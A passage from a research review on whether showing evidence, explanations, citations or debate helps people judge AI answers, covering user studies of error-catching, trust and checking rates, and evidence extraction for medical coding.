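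*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with no hidden document to quote from. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when they heard only one advocate. Accuracy before the debate was low partly because about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy after it was only modestly above the 50% that guessing would give, and far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found with verified quotations, though the two studies used different questions.

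When Carro and colleagues used language models as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the fall was not statistically significant.

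## Do people catch more errors when they see evidence?

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A person who accepts every answer will be right 80% of the time and catch none of the 20 errors. Someone who catches ten of the errors but also rejects ten of the right answers will be right 80% of the time too. Overall accuracy is the same for both people, so an experiment on evidence needs to report separately how often people accepted wrong answers and right ones.

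### Early experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested people with an AI about as accurate as they were. In earlier studies, explanations had improved people's results only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the team, so people would have done best by accepting its every recommendation. The three sets of tasks included judging sentiment and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

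González, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, got a better result with factual questions. They had a model use Wikipedia to answer real questions that people had asked Google. Each participant accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them wrong. Their bonus rose by 15 cents for each right answer they accepted, fell by 15 cents for each wrong answer they accepted, and didn't change when they rejected an answer.

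Seven groups of 75 people took part. One heard only the answer, in a synthetic voice like a home assistant's. Another also heard the model's confidence, which the researchers had adjusted to match more closely how often the model was right. The other five got the confidence and one type of evidence: the Wikipedia sentence containing the answer, the longer passage around it, or a one-sentence summary the researchers wrote. Two of these five groups read the evidence on a screen, and the other three heard it.

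People made the right decision 57.2% of the time when they heard only the answer, 68.1% when they also heard the confidence, and 75.6% when the evidence sentence was added. The sentence helped people both reject wrong answers and accept right ones. They accepted 40% of the wrong answers without the sentence and 34% with it. Since half the answers were wrong, these figures imply that acceptance of right answers rose from about 76% to about 85%.

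Readers did slightly better, accepting 32% of wrong answers with the sentence and 30% with the passage. But no group read the confidence without evidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the evidence and how much from reading instead of listening. The difference between reading and listening can be large. People who read the passage made the right decision 77.6% of the time, compared with 70.4% for those who heard it. The recording lasted 30 to 40 seconds, and a listener cannot skip back to check a detail.

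González and colleagues also chose questions in a way that favoured showing evidence. They removed questions that the model answered correctly but with evidence that didn't justify the answer. In ordinary use, such cases would lead careful people to reject correct answers.

They suggest that evidence worked here because it gave people information they didn't have. In a sentiment task, highlights only mark words that the person can already read. This is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it lets a person verify the answer.

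### Passages compared with a model's explanation

A language model can also read the passages for the user and explain what they show. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of help in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They had 80 people, in five groups of 16, judge whether claims were true. Crowd workers had written the claims to fool other people, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

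One group saw only the claims. A second saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia with each claim, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation it had written from those paragraphs. A fourth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation shown to the third group.

People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. Reading the paragraphs took 2.5 minutes per claim, and reading the explanation took one minute. The results were very different for the 22% of claims on which ChatGPT's verdict was wrong. The table splits each group's results by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict, even for the groups that never saw it.

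| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Each participant saw only four or five such claims, so every figure in the last column comes from about 70 judgements and could be off by a lot.

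The paragraphs didn't help much on these claims either, partly because the search missed some of the evidence. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked at least one sentence needed to check the claim. ChatGPT was right on 67.6% of those claims, compared with 80.4% of the others. So when the search misses evidence, the model is more likely to be wrong, and the reader doesn't have the information needed to notice the error.

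Explanations for both sides reduced the harm from a wrong verdict but removed much of the benefit of a right one. Giving people the paragraphs as well as the explanation did not reliably help. The rise from 35% to 43% was not statistically significant, even though people took 2.7 minutes per claim and so had evidently read the paragraphs.

### Missed errors in extracted data

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, made a similar comparison with more people and a task closer to office work. Their 162 participants checked facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five facts to check, such as where the study took place and what it found, and on average 30% were wrong. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the wrong location was Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland.

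One group could open the whole article as a PDF. Another could open only the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer in a keyword search, and the third could open only an explanation written by a language model.

Correct decisions took 45.8 seconds on average with the article, 33.0 with the paragraphs and 25.4 with the explanation. Accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8% respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the group that saw the explanation accepted too many of the AI's answers. It accepted 86.5% of them, compared with 71.5% for the article and 64.7% for the paragraphs, when only 70% were correct.

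These averages are enough to estimate how many errors each group missed. Let r be the share of right answers that people accepted and m the share of wrong answers they accepted. Then

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3m

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − m)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r and leaves

m = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation, m is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%. The table gives the results for all three groups and the number of mistakes there would be in 1,000 answers if 300 were wrong.

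| What people could open | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Errors missed per 1,000 answers | Right answers rejected per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 26% | 91% | 79 | 64 |
| Three paragraphs | 19% | 84% | 58 | 111 |
| Model's explanation | 60% | 98% | 178 | 14 |

All the figures in the table are derived, and they are approximate because the 30% is an average and the researchers left some responses out of the analysis. Irons and colleagues also compared the groups' accuracy on wrong answers directly, and their chart is consistent with the table. People given the explanation were significantly worse at judging wrong answers than those in either other group.

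The explanation group missed about three times as many errors as the paragraph group but rejected hardly any right answers, so the two groups had nearly the same overall score.

Which aid is best depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the same rates held for an AI that was wrong only 10% of the time. In 1,000 answers, people with the explanation would miss about 60 errors and reject 17 right answers, for an overall accuracy of about 92%. People with the paragraphs would miss only 19 errors but reject 143 right answers, for an accuracy of about 84%. The paragraphs would still be better if missing an error did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. That will often be true, because someone who rejects a right answer may only have to look it up.

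The 60% figure probably overstates the danger of explanations in general. The researchers instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate" even when the answer was wrong, though it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. So participants often read a one-sided argument that they believed was an independent check. A model instructed to look for mistakes would presumably have exposed more of them.

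The analysis also excluded articles for which people had mostly not opened the aid they were offered. It therefore estimates how well each aid works for people who use it, and may overstate how well it works for everyone who has it.

The groups differed most on answers that drew on several parts of an article. For simple facts, such as the study's location or the technology it used, every group was about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people given the whole article were significantly more accurate than people given the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people given the paragraphs, but this difference was not statistically significant.

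Both the explanation and the paragraphs caused problems with these longer answers. People given the explanation accepted far more of them than the other groups did, and people given the paragraphs accepted fewer than those given the whole article. One answer listed predators, changes in spring weather and the loss of eggs and chicks as threats to the capercaillie. If the three paragraphs mentioned only predators, the reader could not tell whether the AI had invented the other threats. Irons and colleagues speculate that people tended to reject an answer when they couldn't confirm all of it. They describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

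### Evidence that people have to open

In their experiment, Si and colleagues showed participants the paragraphs themselves. Chatbots more often give links, which can help users catch an error only if they open the links or treat their presence or absence as a clue.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They were shown answers from an invented AI called Theta. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer in each of four formats: alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three web links, and with both.

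| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With no help, people agreed more often with the wrong answers than with the right ones. This is because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

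Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When people had both explanations and links, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they had neither. But they also agreed with right answers most often when they had both, and if Theta had been right more than about 57% of the time, they would have been more accurate overall with both than with links alone. Most current systems are right much more often than that on questions of this kind, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably add the explanation.

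Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links and didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no links. People who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The comparison isn't a fair test of whether opening links helps, because people chose when to open them and may have done so when they already had doubts.

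Clicking also can't explain the whole effect of the links, because people opened a link for only 25% of the wrong answers that had links. Even if clicking caused the whole difference between 37.0% and 19.5%, it would account for about 4 of the 8 points by which links improved accuracy on wrong answers.

It is unclear where the other 4 points came from. Kim and colleagues suggest that links encourage slower, more careful thought, but people who left the links closed spent hardly longer on each question (1.08 minutes) than people who had no links (about 1.02). Warren and colleagues suggest that the links made the answers more credible, but credibility alone should have made people accept more wrong answers, not fewer. Some of the difference may be due to chance.

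The links were also better than many that real systems provide. The researchers checked that every linked page existed and was relevant, and found that the pages tended to be accurate. Worse links might not have helped, or might have made wrong answers look well supported.

In their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues put the two evidence documents much closer, on the same screen in boxes that participants could click to open. The 208 participants each judged eight of the AI's verdicts, half of which were wrong. This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

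Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right, about twice as often as when it was wrong. They used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 35.5% when they saw only the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty. The type of explanation made no statistically significant difference to how much they relied on the AI.

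The groups got these similar results but read different amounts. Among people given no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of people given one. The explanations may have let some people read fewer documents without missing more errors. Sun, who worked on the experiment, notes that having the evidence so close may have made up for weaknesses in the explanations.

But every participant could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show what difference the evidence made. Without it, people might have used 36% of the wrong verdicts, or 60%. Participants said they used the evidence more than any other source, but people's reports of what influenced them aren't very reliable. In the study by González and colleagues, at least 80% of people in every group that saw a confidence score or evidence called the responses helpful, although the groups differed considerably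 in how often they made the right decision.

### How people catch errors and how they miss them

In several of these experiments, people caught errors because the model contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers could have refuted that answer by dividing the two numbers. Yet people still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Because there were only three such explanations, the difference could partly come from the particular questions.

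Si and colleagues' participants also described how they reached their decisions. When people who saw only the explanation correctly rejected a wrong verdict, 40.7% of their reasons concerned a contradiction in the explanation. For example, ChatGPT called a claim about the death and burial of the judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that showed it was true. When people also saw the paragraphs, 63.5% of the reasons concerned information in them.

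Looking for contradictions is an unreliable way to find errors, because a model can be wrong without contradicting itself. Contradictions will also probably become rarer as models improve, so people who rely on them may miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

When people saw arguments for both sides, they most often chose the one that seemed stronger. This approach fails when one argument relies on an invented fact. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but third, citing Wikipedia, when arguing for it. A reader who sees only the two arguments can't tell which one matches Wikipedia.

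Genuine passages mislead people in other ways. Among people who had evidence, González and colleagues attributed 60% to 65% of wrong decisions to passages that seemed plausible but didn't answer the question. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the model answered Saint Anthony of Padua. The passage shown as evidence described Anthony as a Portuguese priest and friar, and did not mention adoption. Many people accepted the answer, even though the system gave its confidence as 37%.

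Another 30% to 35% of the wrong decisions came from words that the question and the passage shared. For example, the model's answer to one question was that baseball's National League has 30 teams. According to the passage, 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, "with 15 teams in each league". People missed this, apparently because the number 30 was so close to the words "National League", and the model had probably made the same mistake.

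About 50 questions accounted for most of these errors in each group, and about 40 of them were the same in all the groups that had evidence. Changing the length or form of the evidence did little to reduce errors on these questions. People needed a different passage or needed to read the one they had more carefully.

### Why the results differ

Across studies, people accepted from about 19% of wrong answers (with Irons and colleagues' paragraphs) to 83% (with Kim and colleagues' explanations). Differences in the evidence explain only part of this range.

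The experiments differed in how easily people could act on a doubt. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a person who disagreed with Theta had to choose the opposite answer, so someone with a slight doubt and no better idea would probably have agreed. Acting on a doubt was easier in two other experiments. Warren and colleagues let people choose to "do more research" instead of committing to an answer, and González and colleagues fined people for accepting wrong answers but not for rejecting right ones.

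Instructions and time limits also affected how much attention people paid to the evidence. In the first trials of their experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, since they could answer the question without it. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction, and gave people up to five minutes per claim. People paid more attention to the AI after that. They might have accepted wrong verdicts less often with the original question and no time limit.

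Kim and colleagues set no time limit, but they paid everyone a flat $3.75. People took about a minute longer on questions where they opened a link, so opening links lowered their hourly pay. Being watched may also matter. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues held video calls in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. When these people had sources, they checked them 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment, where nobody was watching. It is therefore unclear how much placement explains the high rate of opening in Warren and colleagues' experiment, although having the documents on the same screen probably helped. Warren and colleagues suggest the rate may also have been high because their explanations referred to the documents, or because fact-checking seemed more serious than answering trivia.

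The aids differ most consistently in whether they recommend a verdict. Irons and colleagues draw on earlier automation research, which found that people often benefit when a machine gathers information but become worse at noticing errors when it also makes the decision. Their paragraphs only provided information, while their explanations usually supported the answer.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the people who had only the paragraphs never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so the groups differed both in the form of help they got and in whether they saw a verdict. When ChatGPT was wrong, 65% of judgements matched its verdict in the group with the explanation, compared with 46% in the group with the paragraphs, a gap of 19 points. In Le and colleagues' experiment with house prices, just hiding the prediction reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 20 points. Seeing the verdict could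 therefore account for a gap of this size by itself, and the paragraphs may not have been much better than the explanation as evidence.

A recommended verdict doesn't always have this effect either. Warren and colleagues showed every participant a verdict, and adding an explanation that defended it made no clear difference. The explanations quoted or summarised specific documents that participants could open alongside them, which may have made bad arguments easier to spot.

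Finally, the studies' errors came from different sources. Irons and colleagues asked a model for plausible but wrong answers, and their articles always contained the right ones. In the experiments by González and colleagues and by Si and colleagues, the models made their own mistakes, often because the passage was misleading or incomplete, and the person checking the answer had to rely on the same passage. Such mistakes are much harder to notice than a wrong answer of "Alberta" when the article is about Scotland and never mentions it.

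## Does showing evidence raise trust and adoption, and do users open it?

Pruthi and colleagues cite three older works on trust and adoption. These works are often cited for the idea that explanations make people trust and use a system, but none tested whether people use a system more when they can check its predictions.

### What the older studies measured

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, studied MovieLens, a website that predicts how much a person will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. They showed users 21 ways of presenting a recommendation and asked how likely they would be to see the film. A bar chart of similar users' ratings did best. A statement that MovieLens had been right about the user 80% of the time did almost as well, although it contained nothing about the film. Some explanations did worse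 than no explanation. The answers measured intention, and users could not check whether they would enjoy a film before seeing it. The researchers found no clear effect of explanations on whether people chose films they liked.

In the three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students decided, with help from an automated aid, whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted". Students relied on the aid more without being better able to check it, because knowing why an aid sometimes fails doesn't show whether there is a soldier in a particular slide.

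*"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the 2016 paper on LIME by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, includes a case where explanations rightly reduced trust. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it. After LIME showed them which parts of the photographs had influenced the classifier, only 3 did, and most now mentioned the snow. In another experiment, explanations helped crowd workers choose which of two text classifiers would do better on new documents. In both experiments, people judged a model as a whole, as they would when deciding whether to adopt it, and local explanations are good for that.

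### How an unopened citation can raise trust

A citation can make an answer seem more trustworthy even if nobody opens it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) offers two reasons. One is social proof, the tendency to take other people's endorsement as a sign of quality. A reader who sees a citation may assume that the source supports the answer. The other is that having a way to check the answer can reassure readers even if they never use it.

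It is sensible to treat a citation as a sign that a claim is right when the author is human, because people risk their reputation if they cite a source that doesn't support them. But a program can easily add a link to any answer. If it adds links to right and wrong answers equally often, the presence of a link doesn't help users tell whether an answer is right.

Some users take links and high confidence as proof that the system has already done the checking. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who regularly use AI. One said that a link makes it seem as if the system "actually went in and did research". Another took high confidence to mean that the system had double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

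Ding and colleagues tested the effect of citations on 303 people, who each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences and added zero, one or five citations to relevant pages they found through Google. Some participants instead got random citations, taken from searches for other people's questions. The citations appeared as numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address.

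Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. An increase of about 0.4 is small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of more than 2. Factual questions received ratings about 0.4 higher than other questions, so the kind of question mattered about as much as the citation. The analysis also treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten and some people give high ratings to everything. It therefore overstates the statistical significance of the increase.

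The effect of random citations is even less certain. After adjusting for participants' age, politics and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that adding a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but that trust was 0.27 points lower if the citation was random. The estimated gain from a random citation, compared with no citation, was therefore only about 0.13 points. The paper's abstract describes this as an increase in trust, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance in an experiment of this size.

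The 0.27-point loss is also hard to explain. Participants could discover that a citation was irrelevant only by checking it, and they checked fewer than one in ten of the answers that had citations. Answers whose random citations they checked averaged 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. If a tenth of answers lose 0.6 points, the overall average falls by only 0.06, about a fifth of the reported loss. The researchers also looked for a drop in trust in later answers among people who had found an irrelevant citation, and found none. Chance differences between the groups may account for much of the loss.

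People who checked citations also tended to give lower trust ratings, but they chose which citations to check, so checking may not have reduced their trust. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them, so a person who already doubts an answer is more likely to check it. Finding a bad source could also have caused the doubt. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that assigns some people to check citations and others not to. The experiment would also need to record which answers were right to show whether the extra trust that citations produced was deserved.

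### First impressions

Warren and colleagues also ran a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the snake plant every day. The answer came with no indicator, an indicator of confidence, icons for its sources, or source icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree". Participants couldn't open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment tested only the effect of seeing that an answer had sources.

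The signals had little effect on trust, and none raised it significantly above showing no signal. Trust was slightly higher with source icons or a confidence label than with a confidence percentage, by about 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The small increase that Ding and colleagues found with citations did not clearly reappear in this sample, which was 17 times as large, although the two experiments used different questions and displays.

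People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. An indicator of confidence changed ratings by about as much, even though the researchers had assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. People who saw the indicator rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence ones at 3.62.

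After the researchers told everyone whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Among people who had seen an indicator of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. It fell most after a wrong answer marked as high-confidence.

Outside an experiment, people often never learn whether an answer was right. Someone who accepts a historical date from a chatbot without checking it may repeat it for years. That person has only a first impression to go on, so it still matters that signals can influence it.

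### How often people check

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI chatbots at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 39 never and 14 always. The survey listed seven ways of verifying an answer, including searching online, asking a friend and comparing several chatbots, so a person could verify answers without ever opening a citation. Searching online was the most common method, followed by reviewing the sources the chatbot provided.

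Studies that record behaviour find less checking. Ouyang and Narechania, whose ratings of nine chatbots' references appeared earlier, also watched 12 undergraduates use those chatbots. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 answers from real conversations, along with the user's next message after each one. The conversations came from two collections, one of publicly shared chats and one of chats that users had agreed to provide for research.

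| Study | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues, survey | Saying that one verifies answers some of the time | 94.7% of people |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Moving the mouse over a reference, or clicking on it | Below 25% for every chatbot |
| Biswas and Lin | Asking the chatbot to support or confirm its answer, or disputing it | 28.7% of relevant replies |

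The survey answers are compatible with the recorded behaviour. Someone who checks one answer in ten at random has a 96% chance of checking at least one of 30 answers, and can truthfully say they sometimes verify answers. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, but they left more than 90% of the cited answers unchecked. These figures may overstate checking, because a mouse can pass over a citation number by accident. People with five citations were more than twice as likely to check at least one as people with a single citation, perhaps partly because there were more numbers for the mouse to cross.

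Ouyang and Narechania asked their students to judge the accuracy of each answer, which gave them a reason to look at the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking. If the 12% is a share of references, students opened about one per answer, since ChatGPT gave 9.5 on average, and that is a reasonable amount of checking. If it is a share of answers, they checked much less, opening no references at all for about 88% of answers.

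The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references the researchers had found inaccurate. Ouyang and Narechania see this as a possible "trust gap", in which people accept answers without validating them. They may be right, but satisfaction is not the same as trust. For example, a student who already knew why leaves change colour in autumn, which was one of the questions, could have been satisfied with a right answer without opening a reference. The study had only 12 students, so it is best treated as a pilot.

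How a system presents its sources seems to affect whether users check them. The students hovered over references more often than they clicked them, and several chatbots show a preview of the source on hover. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed also wanted excerpts, so that they could check an answer without reading a whole page. In the earlier experiments, people opened documents on the same screen far more often than web links.

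### Checking in real conversations

The conversations that Biswas and Lin studied contain no record of whether users clicked on links or looked elsewhere, so the 28.7% covers only what people typed. "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although it asks the system that made the claim to confirm it. Someone who opened a source, found that it supported the answer and moved on would count as having accepted the answer without checking.

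A language model classified the replies. One person reviewed samples of its labels and judged 89% correct for replies labelled as checking an answer and 92% correct for those labelled as disputing one. Nobody measured how many such replies the model missed. The 28.7% also excludes answers the user never replied to and replies unrelated to a checkable claim.

Biswas and Lin found that about 31.9% of the relevant answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, while only 1.33% contained a web address. A phrase like "according to the agency's official notice" can reassure readers just as an unopened citation does, but it gives them no link to follow.

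The ratio of 24 to 1 is probably too high. In a small sample of the answers that a program had flagged for such wording, only about two thirds contained it, which would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1. The collections also omit some of what users saw. In the records from Perplexity, about 40% of the answers that seemed to cite something had no surviving link or source, so the share of answers that showed users links is unknown.

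Users questioned answers with links more often than answers without them, though one might expect the opposite if links simply made people more trusting. The ratio of users who asked for support to users who accepted the answer was 1.73 times as high when the answer had a web address as when it had none. The ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who accepted it was 1.86 times as high. These estimates adjust for the platform, the opening topic and the length of the answer. They don't show that links make people more careful, because a chatbot may provide links mainly to users who have already asked for a source or on subjects that people dispute.

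Doubt was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned or disputed about 71% or more of the answers. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. One possible reason is that users often test technical advice immediately. A user who runs a command and sees an error message knows that something is wrong without opening a source.

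### Trust, intention, adoption and justified reliance

Lee and See point out that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Trust, stated intention to use a system, actual adoption and justified reliance therefore each need their own measure. Justified reliance means following a system when it can be expected to do better than the person would alone.

Warren and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answer, told them whether it was right, and then asked how likely they would be to use the chatbot. The average was 3.58 out of 5 among people who had seen a right answer and 1.76 among those who had seen a wrong one. Adding sources or a confidence indicator to the answer made no detectable difference. Because people already knew whether the answer was right, the result can't show whether sources make people want to use a system when they don't know how accurate it is, as is usual when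 they first try one.

The survey shows that behaviour can be very different from such an intention. In the experiment, one wrong answer made most people say they were unlikely to use the chatbot. In the survey, about 81% of respondents had received a false or inaccurate answer from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, although a third of these said it had happened rarely. All of them still used chatbots at least once a month. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots. Regular users have also seen many right answers, and they may find a chatbot useful enough to put up with its mistakes.

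No published field study appears to have tested whether showing evidence increases adoption. Such a study would give some people a system with evidence and others the same system without it, then record who was still using it months later. The conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed all came from people who already used chatbots, so they can't show whether evidence leads people to start. General figures on the growth of AI use can't settle the question either, because developers have often changed their models, prices and features around the time they added citations. Studies in which doctors say they would be willing to use a tool measure intention rather than actual use.

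Even a proven increase in adoption would not show that people were right to rely on the system. Suppose an insurance office handles 1,000 claims a month and has a system that is right 90% of the time. Clerks use it for 600 claims when it shows no citations and for 800 when it does, but they never open the citations. The system makes 20 mistakes on the extra 200 claims. If clerks are right 80% of the time on their own, they would have made 40 mistakes on those claims, so showing citations halved the mistakes. If they are right 95% of the time, they would have made 10, so showing citations doubled them. In either case, clerks could catch some of the 20 mistakes by opening the citations, if the sources were good enough to reveal them.

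## How do systems find evidence in patient records?

The record of a hospital stay can contain hundreds of notes by doctors, nurses and radiologists, so it takes longer to check than a single web page. A doctor who is new to the patient may have only minutes to read it. *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Flynn and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors cause around 795,000 serious harms a year in the United States. Many diagnostic errors happen because information doesn't reach the person who needs it.

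### Why records are hard to search

Evidence makes up a tiny part of a record. For *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), professional coders marked the evidence in hospital charts that averaged 19,372 tokens, about 25 times as long as the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues used. The coders marked about 13 spans per chart, averaging about two tokens each, so only about one token in 700 was evidence.

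Much of the rest is repetition, because doctors often copy text from earlier notes. A copied sentence that was true on Monday may be false by Thursday, but it still appears in Thursday's note as if it were new. Many sentences also mention an illness the patient doesn't have, such as "no sign of pneumonia" or a line about the patient's father having had pneumonia. Some abbreviations are also ambiguous, such as "hr", which can mean "hour" or "heart rate".

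Sometimes the evidence is missing from the released records. Most research uses MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public collections of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. The hospital's coders worked from each patient's whole chart, but the MIMIC-IV release includes only the discharge summaries for the coded stays. *From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to look for support for nearly 1.8 million code assignments in these summaries, and the model found none for 20.6%. The model probably overlooked some evidence, but MIMIC-III is also missing records. More than 37% of the hospital stays that Cheng and colleagues' coders reviewed lacked the surgeon's notes on operations.

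A classifier trained on such data has to predict some codes from documents that don't support them. It can do this only by using clues that tend to appear with the code, like the ward name in the earlier pneumonia example. If the system must always show a passage, it will show one for these codes too.

### Medical coding

Hospitals turn each patient's record into a list of standard codes, mainly for billing. The American version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) has about 69,000 diagnosis codes, such as I10 for high blood pressure. Coders record what doctors have already written rather than diagnosing patients themselves. Coding is therefore a good task for systems that show evidence, because a person can often check a code by reading a few words of the record.

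Mullenbach and colleagues introduced CAML, an influential coding system, in 2018. Earlier attention models computed one set of weights for the whole document, but a chart may need a dozen codes, each with its own evidence. CAML therefore gives every code ℓ its own learned vector u_ℓ. If hₜ is the vector for the text around word t, the attention that code ℓ gives to that word is

α_ℓₜ = exp(u_ℓ · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(u_ℓ · hₛ)

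A system can use the X-ray report to predict the code for pneumonia and the surgeon's note to predict the code for a broken hip. The words it weights most heavily serve as evidence.

For several years, no public dataset recorded which words justified which codes, so researchers could only show examples of such highlights that looked reasonable. Cheng and colleagues made the first one, called MDACE, from MIMIC-III. It has 302 charts coded for the hospital's bill, with 3,934 evidence spans. Of those charts, 52 are also coded for the doctors' fees, with 5,563 spans.

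The second set has more spans from fewer charts because the two teams had different instructions. The hospital-billing team stopped once they had enough evidence for a code, as coders normally do. The professional-fee team marked all the evidence they could find, which took much longer. On three trial charts, agreement between the two coders in each team was 0.53 for hospital billing and 0.24 for professional fees, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose above 0.95 after they discussed their differences. The figures from before the discussion better indicate how much two coders working alone would differ, although some of the disagreement came from marking the same fact in different places.

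Cheng and colleagues compared several methods on the hospital-billing discharge summaries. CAML's attention averaged a token F1 of 21.4, but its three training runs gave very different results. A newer model's attention scored 36.2 when trained without evidence annotations and 43.0 when trained with them, while a tagger scored 40.4. Pruthi and colleagues had found that attention trained on annotations beat their tagger only when they had fewer than about 100 annotated reviews. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, it beat the tagger with 181 annotated summaries, perhaps because these had to cover hundreds of codes.

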